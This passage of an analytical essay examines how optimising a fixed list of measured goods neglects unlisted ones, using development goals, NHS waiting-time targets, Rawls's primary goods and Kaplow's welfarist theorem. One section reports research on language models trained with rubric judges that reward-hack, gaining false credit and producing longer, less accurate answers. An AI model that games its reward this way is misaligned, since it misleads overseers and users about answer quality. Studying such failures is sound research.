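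These findings are mainly about attention. A good can disappear from conference papers without getting worse in people's lives, and the case studies don't establish that fewer adults could read as a result, for example. Spending comes closer to a test of effort substitution, because a donor's budget is a common resource, as the theorems assume. Fukuda-Parr and her colleagues tabulated how much rich donor countries committed to different sectors. The amounts below are yearly averages in millions of 2011 dollars.

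| Sector | Share, 1995–2000 | Share, 2007–2011 | Amount, 1995–2000 | Amount, 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social services, all | 43% | 55% | 15,842 | 46,232 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1% | 7% | 410 | 5,717 |
| Water and sanitation | 10% | 7% | 3,559 | 5,885 |
| Economic infrastructure | 32% | 22% | 11,844 | 18,192 |
| Agriculture | 7% | 5% | 2,760 | 4,582 |

The prediction fits the shares of aid well, but the amounts less well. A larger share went to social services, which the goals emphasised, and a smaller share to roads, power and farming, which they mostly left out. Total aid across these sectors more than doubled, so agriculture received 66 per cent more than before even as its share shrank. Some amounts did fall between 2001 and 2006, when commitments to economic infrastructure dipped slightly and those to growing food crops dropped from 161 million dollars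 to 101 million. They later recovered, though Fukuda-Parr and colleagues credit the renewed interest in food to the 2008 price crisis, not to the goals. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the stock of resources is fixed, whereas aid grew enough to spare most of the unlisted sectors an absolute loss.

Goods on the list could lose out too. Water and sanitation had a target but lost share. Hunger and employment also had targets, but these came under the broader poverty goal, where the income target overshadowed them. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues class these two targets among the "poor cousins" that made little difference.

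We also can't read the HIV row as the effect of listing HIV, because a strong lobby can bring about both the listing and the funding. The case study on global diseases concluded that support for fighting HIV did more to get it listed than the listing did to increase support. An activist movement was already growing and attracting money, and the head of UNAIDS, the UN's agency for the disease, made sure HIV got onto the list.

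Fukuda-Parr and colleagues accept that the goals did good by making poverty a worldwide priority. School enrolment, child survival and access to water all improved overall, though unevenly. They object to using a short list as a whole agenda. They were writing while the UN prepared the successor list, the Sustainable Development Goals. A UN conference in 2012 had already asked for goals that were concise, easy to communicate and limited in number, the same properties that had caused the earlier omissions. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues also warned against rejecting a goal for lack of data, since the data may be missing because governments neglected the problem.

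### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the Department of Health in England had every organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) rated each year with up to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, and a few "key targets", many of them about waiting times, mattered most. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public shaming and a higher risk of being sacked, while good ratings brought more autonomy.

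Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared England before and after the star ratings, and also with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had none. The listed goods improved a great deal. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. In March 2003, hospitals in England reported virtually nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

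The ambulance service allows a rough comparison between a target alone and a target with a reward attached. For its first six years, the target had rather little effect by itself. From 1996, ambulance trusts (the local bodies that run the service) were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. The target began to count towards trusts' star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust was reaching nearly 70 per cent.

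Some of the reported improvement was false. A government inspectorate found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and a graph of the reported times shows a spike at eight minutes where there should be a smooth decline. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey recalled spending less than four hours. The National Audit Office found that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases, junior staff had simply followed a bad procedure. The listed goods therefore improved less than reported, whether or not anyone took effort away from unlisted goods.

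One hospital met its eye clinic's waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. This is a clear case of effort substitution, because new and returning patients needed the same clinic hours and only new patients counted towards the target. Staff filled in incident forms for all patients, and these showed that 25 people lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays. Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The case closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the evidence comes from only one hospital.

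The ratings also failed to reflect the quality of some care without evidently harming it. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its critical care for adults, so patients could not use the stars to judge that care. But the study compared hospitals with one another, so it is not evidence that the ratings made critical care worse.

It is hard to say how common the harmful cases were. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and most of what Bevan and Hood know about abuses came out piecemeal, through inquiries and anecdotes. They conclude that nobody knows how far the gains were real, or how far losses elsewhere offset them. (They use "gaming" more broadly than Kelman and Friedman do, so that it covers the eye clinic as well as the false figures.)

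In a more systematic study, Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to examine one target, the four-hour limit in emergency departments. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and the researchers found no evidence of any of the dysfunctional effects that others had predicted.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kelman and Friedman studied emergency departments and the eye clinic treated outpatients. Still, Bevan and Hood report British Medical Association surveys in which doctors described hospitals cancelling operations during the weeks when officials measured waiting times. If these cancellations did widespread harm, it should show up in data from every trust. Doctors in the same surveys also described hospitals bringing in extra staff. A hospital with money to hire more people could have sped up emergency care without taking anything from other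 patients.

The targets may also have given some protection to the goods they left out, because they were thresholds. A hospital that meets a four-hour limit gains nothing by cutting the wait to two hours. The ambulance trusts seem to have treated their target this way, aiming for 75 per cent and then stopping. Bevan and Hood count this as a defect, since a trust that is doing better than its target has a reason to let its performance fall.

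### Language models trained on checklists

One training method for language models comes close to maximising a list without limit, which neither donors nor hospitals do. When developers train a model to do mathematics, a program can check each answer. Nobody has such a program for medical advice, so developers write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A second model, the judge, ticks off the criteria that an answer meets, and a weighted sum of the ticks becomes the reward. The training algorithm uses the rubric, which is an index, as the objective to maximise, and adjusts the model over hundreds of rounds so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

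Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to distinguish false credit from omission. They trained a small open model on about 12,500 medical questions, and separately on about 19,800 scientific ones. A weak judge gave the rewards in some runs and a strong judge gave them in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the answers again.

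With the weak judge, much of the progress was illusory. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria the model had newly been credited with meeting and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 per cent early in training to 65 per cent with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. The weak judge would accept, for example, one half of a two-part requirement, or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. As with the "corrected" ambulance times, the score improved and the listed good didn't, although here the judge made the mistake.

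Even with the strong judge, the answers got worse in ways that the rubric mostly didn't cover. When the panel compared medical answers, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions if it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent if it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

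Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 per cent to checking that claims were true or to things an answer should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics did give accuracy a little weight, so part of the problem is that it was underweighted rather than left out entirely.

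Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link only as a correlation, and they had the resources for only one training run per set-up. Their reference panel also consists of models, which may miss the same things as the judges they were used to check.

### Omission or addition?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured a similar decline but argues that the main cause is the weighted sum. An answer that gets the one vital decision wrong can win back the points with easy extras, such as a reminder to drink enough water. The experiment used HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with detailed marking criteria. The researchers recorded a model's score on those criteria, which they call coverage. They also scored it on separate criteria, written by practising clinicians and kept out of training, that measure whether the answer gets the decision right for this user. They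 call this second score appropriateness.

After training on medical rubrics, a small model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever" it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral to a doctor shouldn't be buried in text. The pattern held in all three training runs and in a larger model. (Here too a model did the marking, not clinicians.)

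In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell by more than a third, from 55.8 to 35.9, within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Stopping at step 50 would not have prevented this drop, whereas stopping early would have helped in the recommender example.

The researchers then changed how the criteria were combined but kept their wording. They sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, so easy extras could no longer make up for a missed essential. Appropriateness ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. When the judge instead gave one overall mark for the whole checklist, appropriateness ended at 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent made almost no difference, and neither did changing the weights.

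A weighted sum can sacrifice even a listed good if the others are easier to raise. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some of the qualities on a rubric steadily declined as the total score rose. Something similar may have happened to hunger and employment, which were both listed in the Millennium Development Goals.

But the sum can't explain all of the loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of what remained to the groups still being added together. Yet in a version with a single group, where there was nothing left to add, appropriateness still ended at only 36.9. More than half of the loss remained whichever way the researchers combined the criteria. Omission is a likely cause of at least part of that remaining loss, along with errors by the judge.

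Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, less than the roughly one point from a mere paraphrase, because no criterion forbade such tests. In the terms of Ben's index, the harm of a needless test had a weight of zero. The researchers then reworked the groups and added a clause to each that cancels its credit if the answer does something harmful. With this change, recommending the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics that language models write. If a rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can violate that criterion without losing any credit. *RubricArmor* also addresses this by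 searching for the missing criteria and adding them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that appropriateness fell in three of the four subjects it covers, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. They disagreed about science, where one nearly always preferred the trained model and the other preferred the untrained one in nine cases out of ten. The model trained on science rubrics also improved from 41.1 to 44.7 per cent on a hard science exam that had no rubric, as one would expect if the skill that earns rubric points also helps with the exam. The improvement in writing is still unexplained. One suggestion is that the model works new material into the whole of a piece of writing but adds it at the end of medical advice.

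The researchers also trained a model to imitate sample answers that came with the same collection of rubrics, without rewarding it for a score. Its appropriateness rose from 54.1 before training to 66.3. Some of that gain may come from copying answers better than its own, and its score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent. But answers became less appropriate when training maximised the checklist score, not when the model only imitated material from the collection.

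## Rawls's primary goods and the goods his critics found missing

Rawls had a different purpose for his list from the ministers and model developers who turned theirs into targets. He wanted citizens who disagree about what makes a life good to be able to agree on who is worse off, and on what they may claim from one another. He introduced primary goods in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and kept revising his account of them, partly in response to critics. His final version of the list, published in 2001, has five kinds of goods:

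1. Basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience.
2. Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a variety of opportunities to choose from.
3. The powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility.
4. Income and wealth.
5. The social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth.

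Each of Rawls's primary goods is a fact about institutions, or about a person's place in them, that other people can check. The list includes the equal rights that support self-respect, but not the feeling itself.

### Why Rawls chose means

Rawls defended this choice in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, an essay in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). He imagines a society with two groups. One group values beauty, contemplation and the gentle care of nature, while the other enjoys risk, rivalry and self-discipline. Each finds the other's way of life distasteful. A government that ranked everyone by how well their lives were going would have to use a standard that one group rejects. But both groups can agree that they need liberty of conscience, some choice of work and an income. Rawls thought this partial agreement was enough to settle questions of justice.

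Rawls based the list on a view of citizens as people with two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He did not base it on what most people happen to want. Liberty of conscience is on the list because people can't freely examine and change their beliefs without it. Rawls acknowledged that his original book had been ambiguous about the basis for the list.

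In a note to the essay, he contrasts his index with a utilitarian comparison by writing each as a function:

$$w = u(x, y) \qquad\qquad g = f(x_i, p)$$

In the first, $w$ is a person's overall satisfaction, $x$ is her circumstances, including her property and rights, and $y$ is everything about her that affects her satisfaction, such as her desires and abilities. In the second, $g$ is the index of primary goods and $x_i$ is person $i$'s share of them. The constant $p$ replaces $y$ and describes what Rawls assumed all citizens have in common, namely the moral powers and the ability to cooperate in society over a complete life.

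Because $p$ is constant, tastes make no difference to the index. Rawls compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with another who is distraught without expensive wines. If their incomes are equal, they have the same index, even though one is much less satisfied. Rawls thought this was right, because people have some part in forming their tastes and can adjust them to the income they expect. He thought it unfair to give the frugal person less to protect the other from the results of poor foresight. In his view, wanting something badly does not give anyone a claim on common resources, just as a tolerant state gives no weight to how strongly believers object to other people's religions.

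But $y$ also contains illnesses and disabilities, which people mostly don't choose and can't adjust. The constant removes those from the comparison as well.

### Two principles and one index

Rawls's first principle of justice gives everyone the same basic liberties. His second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. Offices must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. He called the second condition the *difference principle*.

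Rawls's principles have a strict order, with basic liberties first, fair opportunity second and the difference principle third. No amount of income makes up for the loss of a basic liberty, whereas in the planner's weighted average enough extra income could make up for a loss of any other good.

Once everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities, citizens can still differ in their powers, their income and wealth, and the social bases of their self-respect. Comparing them on all of these would take a weighted index. Rawls left that problem open and mostly worked with what he called the simplest form of the difference principle, which measures people only by the income and wealth they can expect over a lifetime. His list has five headings, but the goal is usually to raise only one of them, income and wealth, for the worst off.

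### Leisure

Suppose a government is choosing between two sets of labour laws. Under the first, the worst-off worker earns 10 dollars an hour for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, or 20,000 dollars a year. Under the second, which removes the limit on working hours, she earns 8 dollars an hour for twelve hours a day, or 24,000 dollars a year. The longer day leaves her almost no time to herself after travel and sleep, and she prefers the first arrangement. But if income is the only measure, the difference principle favours the second, because it gives the worst off 4,000 dollars more.

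The economist Richard Musgrave raised the problem of leisure in 1974. He was mainly concerned about people who could earn more but prefer free time. An index based on income counts them as badly off and so gives them a claim on people who work.

Rawls suggested two ways to deal with this. One is to assume that everyone works a standard day. At eight hours a day, the second arrangement would pay only 16,000 dollars, so the first is better. The other is to add leisure to the index. If the standard working day is eight hours, a full-time worker has sixteen hours of leisure and someone who does no work has twenty-four. Rawls proposed to count the extra eight hours as worth as much as the whole index of the worst-off full-time worker. A surfer with no income would then be no worse off than that worker. *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) quotes Rawls's conclusion, from a 1988 footnote, that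 people who surf all day off Malibu "would not be entitled to public funds".

This proposal puts a price on leisure. If 2,000 extra hours a year are worth as much as an income of 20,000 dollars, each hour is worth 10 dollars. Rawls discusses only people with more leisure than the standard amount. If the same price applied to people with less, our worker would lose 1,000 hours under the second arrangement, worth 10,000 dollars, and be left with the equivalent of 14,000. Any price above 4 dollars an hour gives the ranking she would give herself. But the price is the same for everyone, including a worker who would gladly work twelve hours a day for the extra money, so an index that includes leisure can still conflict with what people prefer.

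Adding leisure to the index also changes who counts as worst off. Without it, the surfer is at the bottom and has a strong claim to support, which he loses once leisure is counted. *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (Van Parijs, 1991) makes a liberal case for an unconditional basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. A commentary published by BIEN, a basic income network, discusses Piachaud's objection that this overlooks the difference between people who choose not to work and people who can't find a job. People who choose not to work value their leisure at least as much as the lowest wage, so on Rawlsian grounds only those who can't find a job would have a claim. The commentary defends Van Parijs's view that both groups are entitled to the income.

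Rawls counted leisure on the condition that society make sure opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. Without that condition, a person looking for a job would have the same index as the surfer, because her unemployed hours would also count as leisure. Udell (2018), in *Rawls, Libertarianism, and the Employment Problem*, proposes adding employment to the list of primary goods, which would lead to a principle of full employment.

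### Health and disability

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that an index based on income makes no allowance for special medical needs. Suppose two people each have $20,000 a year, but one must spend $4,000 on medicine. Their index is the same, and the difference principle gives neither a claim to more.

Sen made a more general objection in *Equality of What?*. The disabled man in the pleasure-wizard example fares badly under utilitarianism. Under the difference principle, his disability counts neither for nor against him, because the index includes only his primary goods. Sen thought this missed what the goods are for, which is to enable people to do things such as feed and dress themselves, move around, hold a job and take part in public life. He objected to using goods to measure advantage at all, so a longer list would not fully answer him.

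In 1982 Rawls conceded the difficulty and put it aside. He assumed that everyone's physical and psychological capacities fell within a normal range, because he thought a theory of justice should begin with people who can cooperate fully throughout their lives. He hoped to extend it first to ordinary illness and then to harder cases. If it could not cover even ordinary illness, he wrote, "the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned".

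Rawls's later reply relies on three features of the index. His principles settle only its general form, and lawmakers work out the details. Income and wealth can include services the government provides. And the index measures what people in a given social position can expect over a whole life, not what each of them receives. Suppose each member of the lowest income class has 18,000 dollars in cash and health cover that costs an average of 2,000. Everyone in the class has an index of 20,000, even if one person needs no treatment in a given year and another needs 30,000 dollars' worth. Citizens' representatives would set the level of cover once they knew how common various illnesses were and what treatment cost. They would raise it until any further increase would take so much from schools, pensions and investment that it lowered the overall expectations of the least advantaged.

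Rawls held that people need medical care to use their liberties and opportunities, and did not regard it only as a supplement to income. In his view, treatment that returns people to normal life is therefore very urgent, whereas cosmetic medicine is not obviously a need. He drew here on the philosopher Norman Daniels, who had extended Rawls's theory to health by appealing to opportunity. Nine reports that Daniels now considers his approach largely compatible with the capability view.

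This answers Arrow's objection for people who fall ill and recover. It helps less with lasting disability, because health cover can pay for a wheelchair but not for surroundings that accommodate it. Nine discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that primary goods theories entitle everyone to the same standard package of resources. A wheelchair user needs a wider parking space than other drivers, so no single standard space suits everybody. Nine replies that society could standardise the car park instead of the space, so that every car park had some wide spaces. That seems right, but deciding how many wide spaces to provide still requires knowing what different people can do with a space of a given width, which the index doesn't show.

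Rawls thought it obvious that we have duties towards people with disabilities too severe for them to cooperate in the usual way, but he said he did not know whether his theory could explain how much those duties weigh against other claims. He suggested that Sen's work on basic capabilities might be an essential complement to his theory in such cases.

### Care for dependants

In the 1990s, the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay objected that assuming everyone cooperates fully throughout life also overlooks the people who look after others. Everybody depends on someone else's care for part of their life, and the people who provide it, mostly women, often lose earnings as a result. Kittay wanted the list to include care, so that people could count on receiving it when they were dependent and on getting support when they had to give it.

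Suppose two workers work the same hours and earn 20,000 dollars each, but one goes home every evening to care for her father, who has dementia. If leisure means all time away from a job, they have equal leisure as well as equal income. Counting leisure as a good, the remedy for the surfer, could even make matters worse. If the daughter gave up her job to care for her father full time, and the index counted only paid work as work, she would have eight extra hours of "leisure" a day and no more claim to support than the surfer.

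Rawls need not accept that result, because he called raising children socially necessary labour. Discussing the philosopher Susan Moller Okin's criticisms, he wrote that women had long borne an unjust share of this work and that a just society must either equalise the burden or compensate them for it. One proposal he took up was that a wife's work in raising children should legally entitle her to an equal share of her husband's earnings during the marriage. If they divorced, she would also receive an equal share of the increase in the value of the family's assets.

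But this gives a carer a claim on her husband's income, which doesn't help a single parent or the daughter in the example. A Rawlsian could go further by extending what Rawls said about health, counting care as work and including publicly funded home help in people's expectations. This would bring the index closer to what Kittay wanted without adding a new heading to the list, but someone would still have to notice that an evening nursing a parent isn't leisure.

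### Does Rawls's theory maximise anything?

Rawls denied that a person's share of primary goods measures her well-being or even approximates her good as she sees it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy goes wrong by departing from the human's true utility, but Rawls was not trying to raise anyone's utility. He thought it a serious philosophical misunderstanding to read the difference principle as a rule for maximising the well-being of the worst off, although Sen and Williams note that economists commonly use it that way.

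Sen and Williams also point out that utilitarianism, as a standard for public action, has to assume a supreme body that chooses states of affairs for the whole society. Rawls instead divides the responsibility between society, which maintains the liberties and opportunities and provides a fair share of the other primary goods, and citizens, who decide what to do with them. His principles apply to the main political and economic institutions taken together, which he called the basic structure. They don't apply directly to the internal life of families or churches, and a government need not test every policy against the difference principle. Adjusting a few instruments, such as the amount of income exempt from tax, might be enough.

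The priority of liberty also rules out some effective ways of raising the index. A government could tax people on their natural talents instead of their earnings, so that a gifted person owed the same amount however little she worked. Rawls rejected this, partly because nobody can measure talent well enough but mainly because the tax would force able people into highly paid jobs. They might be unable to afford a worthy but badly paid vocation. The planner who sent Ben to a distant city had no such reason to hold back, because his index did not protect time with friends.

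Rawls thought it would be unreasonable for a conception of justice to require each generation to keep raising the incomes of the worst off, and he allowed for a just society in which capital had stopped accumulating. He left it to people to decide how hard they work, and therefore how much there is to share.

There is a good case, then, that Rawls's theory is not an optimiser, but within these limits the difference principle does tell a society to maximise something. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls says that the basic structure should make the lifetime expectations of the least advantaged "as great as possible", given the institutions that secure liberty and opportunity. He later discussed Derek Parfit's example of three possible constitutions for India in 1800. Indians and British would have index scores of 100 and 100 under the first, 120 and 110 under the second, and 115 and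 140 under the third. The difference principle selects the third because its worst-off group has the highest score, 115. But if that group scored five points more than the worst-off group under the second only because its members worked much longer hours, and the index left out hours, the ranking could be wrong in the same way as it was for the worker with 24,000 dollars.

Rawls's index of primary goods is probably best described as something to be maximised within constraints. Rawls insisted that the difference principle is fundamentally a principle of reciprocity, under which the better off may gain only in ways that also benefit those who have less. This explains why he wanted to maximise the index of the worst off, but they are still the people who can be harmed when the index omits a good.

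The constraints protect many unlisted goods. Ben's friendships are safer under Rawls's principles than under the planner's, since freedom of association and free choice of occupation mean that no official can order him to move. The protection is incomplete because laws affect which choices are affordable. A legislature that compared only incomes could leave workers free to choose their occupation and still set taxes and labour laws under which only distant jobs, or jobs with twelve-hour days, paid enough to live on.

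Rawls also did not want to write the difference principle into a constitution for courts to enforce, because it is too difficult to judge whether an economy satisfies it. He wanted constitutions to guarantee a social minimum that covers basic human needs, a threshold that is fairly easy to check. He left the maximising to legislatures, and expected them to make only a rough approximation in good faith. A legislature that approximates in this way has less reason to sacrifice unlisted goods for every small gain in income, although it could not use the index to detect when it had sacrificed too much.

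### What the additions show

Leisure and health entered Rawls's theory after economists pointed out that they were missing, and others have proposed adding care and employment. Arrow and Musgrave found the first two gaps by thinking about particular cases, within three years of the book's publication. Nobody had run a society on Rawls's index, so people can find at least some omissions before they do harm.

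However, Rawls's critics were looking for goods whose absence everyone already knew to be bad. People had suffered from overwork and illness for centuries before he wrote, which is presumably why the critics noticed the gaps so fast. The work Kittay described is just as familiar, but her objection came more than twenty years after the book. We cannot estimate from this history how many other goods are still missing.

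Rawls made a related point about his own book, which contained little about race and gender. He acknowledged the omission but wrote that "an omission is not as such a fault". Whether it is one depends on whether the theory can deal with the question once somebody raises it. By that standard, his list does well on leisure and ordinary illness. He had also left many details of the index, including most of the weights, for citizens' representatives to fill in when they knew more about their society. The standard is reasonable for a theory that people are still debating, but less reassuring for an index that a government is already maximising, because any omission harms the people at the bottom until someone corrects it.

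Thomas Pogge, who defends measuring justice by resources, describes one way to make such corrections. Nine quotes his suggestion that if many people lack vital functionings, this may be a good reason to revise the criterion. This method reveals a problem only after people already lack these functionings, and it requires researchers to keep measuring things that the index leaves out.

Some missing goods are harder to add to the index than others. Rawls accepted leisure because it has a reasonably objective measure and is open to public view. He said the index could, if necessary, include people's developed talents and even physical pain, but he thought it much better to leave these out because information about them is harder to get and agree on. Vallentyne notes that a primary goods theory can count personal resources such as abilities. But Rawls chose primary goods so that people could publicly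 agree on who has how much. Someone who works full time in constant, untreatable pain may have the same index as a healthy colleague. Recording the difference would require the kind of information about a person's inner life that Rawls designed the index to avoid.

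## The argument that a fixed index can make everyone worse off

Rawls measured people's shares of goods, regardless of what those goods did for them. Louis Kaplow, who works on law and economics at Harvard, argues against this in *Primary Goods, Capabilities,…or Well-Being?* (2007). If a theory judges people's situations by several kinds of means, he argues, society can generally make everyone better off by departing from what the theory recommends. Adding leisure or health to the list, as Musgrave and Arrow suggested, would not answer his objection. It applies to any such list offered as an ideal, meaning an account of what ultimately matters when we compare people's lives.

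### The argument step by step

Kaplow (2008), in *The Theory of Taxation and Public Economics*, goes through the argument again. It has roughly these steps:

1. The goods on such lists are mostly means. Nourishment, mobility and income matter for what people get out of them. If some listed goods are ends, they are parts of well-being and not the whole of it.
2. There are several of them, so the theory needs a rule for combining them into one assessment.
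3. The theory applies the same list and the same rule to everyone, and it doesn't take the rule from each person's own well-being.
4. Except by coincidence, the mix of goods that scores best is therefore not the mix that is best for the people concerned.
5. An ideal that tells society to leave everyone worse off than they could be is unacceptable.

Step 2 is necessary. If only income affected people's lives, the only way to make everyone better off would be to give everyone more income, and an index of income could not go wrong in this way.

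Kaplow first considers a society in which everyone is the same. Suppose each person has 10 units of resources to divide between income ($x$) and free time ($y$), and everyone's well-being is $\sqrt{xy}$. The best division is 5 and 5, which gives a well-being of 5. A government that maximises the index $x^{0.8}y^{0.2}$ will choose 8 and 2 instead, and everyone's well-being will be 4. Both goods are on the list, and the only mistake is in the weights. If the government left free time out of the index, it would choose 10 and 0, and well-being would be zero. Kaplow's argument therefore also covers omitted goods, since leaving a good out is the extreme case of giving it the wrong weight, namely zero.

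Even well-chosen weights can fail when people value goods differently. Suppose Ann's well-being is $3x + y$ and Ben's is $x + 3y$, so she cares mainly about income and he mainly about free time. (They are not the Ana and Ben of the planner's table.) They start with equal shares. Then Ann takes over Ben's shifts and his pay, and half a unit of each good is lost because she earns less when she is tired and the new arrangement means more travelling.

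| | Ann's income and free time | Ben's income and free time | Well-being of each | Index $x + y$ of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 20 | 10 |
| After the swap | (9.5, 0) | (0, 9.5) | 28.5 | 9.5 |

Both are much better off, and both have a lower index. (Real people would stop before giving up all their free time, but straight-line formulas keep the arithmetic simple.) A government that maximised the total of the two index scores, or the lower of them, would have to forbid the swap. Kaplow concludes more generally that people would want to trade their way out of the allocation the theory prescribes, so a government could keep that allocation only by banning trades that benefit everybody.

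Changing the weights doesn't help. If income has weight $a$ and free time has weight $b$, the total index falls from $10(a+b)$ to $9.5(a+b)$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The lower of the two scores also falls. An index with a different shape could rank this swap as an improvement, but no common index can match both Ann's and Ben's rankings of every pair of bundles, since they rank some pairs in opposite orders. Only an index that uses Ann's weights for Ann and Ben's for Ben always matches both, and that index is a measure of their well-being.

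In this example, the harm arises when a swap wastes some of the goods but less than a third of them. Ann and Ben would want such a swap, but it would lower the index, giving the government a reason to object. If nothing went to waste, the index would stay at 10 and the government would have no reason to object. If more than a third went to waste, Ann and Ben would not want to swap.

### The theorem of 2001

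Kaplow's case against lists rests on a broader result. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved that any method of ranking social states can favor one in which everyone is worse off if it gives independent weight to something other than people's well-being, such as a list of goods, desert or fair procedure.

Let $F$ be a rule that gives each social state a number, with higher numbers for better states, and let $u_i(s)$ be person $i$'s well-being in state $s$. The rule is non-welfarist if it sometimes gives different numbers to two states in which everyone is equally well off. The theorem needs one more assumption, which is that there is some good that makes everyone better off when each person has more of it, and that $F$ is continuous in this good. Continuity means that tiny changes in the amounts of the good never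 make $F$ jump. The proof has three steps:

1. Because $F$ is non-welfarist, there are two states $s$ and $t$ such that $u_i(s) = u_i(t)$ for everyone but $F(s) > F(t)$.
2. Give everyone in $t$ a little more of the good, and call the result $t'$. If the extra amount is small enough, continuity guarantees that $F(s)$ is still greater than $F(t')$.
3. Everyone is better off in $t'$ than in $t$, and so better off than in $s$. By the Pareto principle $t'$ is better than $s$, but $F$ ranks it lower.

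In $s$, Ann and Ben have equal shares. In $t$, Ann has 6⅔ units of income and no free time, while Ben has 6⅔ units of free time and no income. Each has a well-being of 20 in both states, but each one's index is 10 in $s$ and 6⅔ in $t$. If each then gets 0.3 more units of income in $t$, Ann's well-being rises to 20.9 and Ben's to 20.3, but each one's index is still only about 7, compared with 10 in $s$.

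Kaplow notes that $F$ has to be continuous only in that one good, so it can still change abruptly when, say, somebody violates a right. The assumption does exclude rules that rank states by well-being and use fairness, or a list, only to break ties, when everyone is exactly as well off in both states. Such a rule would rank $s$ above $t$, but the slightest addition to everyone's income in $t$ would reverse the ranking, so the second step of the proof would fail. This kind of rule is of little use to Rawls or Sen, because exact ties are rare and the list would almost never matter.

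The theorem shows that a conflict exists but not that it is large. Suppose a government ranks laws by the total well-being they produce, plus one point if parliament has debated them properly. It would reject an undebated law that made Ann and Ben each 0.4 points better off, since 0.8 is less than one, but it would accept one that gave them 0.6 each. A small weight on procedure therefore sacrifices only a little well-being. The index $x + y$ does more damage, up to 8.5 points each in the swap, because it replaces well-being entirely instead of adding something to it.

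### The exchange of 2003 and 2004

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) replied in a comment in the same journal. They accepted the proof but thought it depended on strong assumptions and was narrower than its title suggested. Their main point was that social choice theorists, who study rules for turning individual preferences into collective rankings, usually call a rule "welfarist" only if it treats well-being the same way in every possible society. The 2001 theorem considers one society at a time, with a fixed set of people whose preferences don't change.

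Kaplow and Shavell (2004) answered by separating two requirements. The first is that within any society, only people's well-being affects the ranking. The second is that the ranking doesn't vary between societies for reasons unrelated to well-being. Suppose that, because of their different histories, one country maximises total well-being while its neighbour maximises the well-being of its worst-off citizens. Each country meets the first requirement, but the method as a whole fails the second. Kaplow and Shavell agreed that their theorem didn't rule out such a method without further assumptions, though they found those assumptions compelling. They considered this irrelevant because the principles they were attacking all break the first requirement. For example, someone who believes that punishment should fit the crime may prefer one legal system to another for her own society, even if everyone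 is equally well off under both.

Kaplow and Shavell are right about fixed lists. The index $x + y$ breaks the first requirement even when we consider only Ann and Ben. But, as the comment suggests, someone who cares about resources could still respect everyone's own ranking of their lives within each society, while using facts about income or health to decide how to compare one person with another. Equivalent income works this way. The theorem allows measures that take goods into account, provided they never contradict people's rankings of their own lives.

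### More of everything

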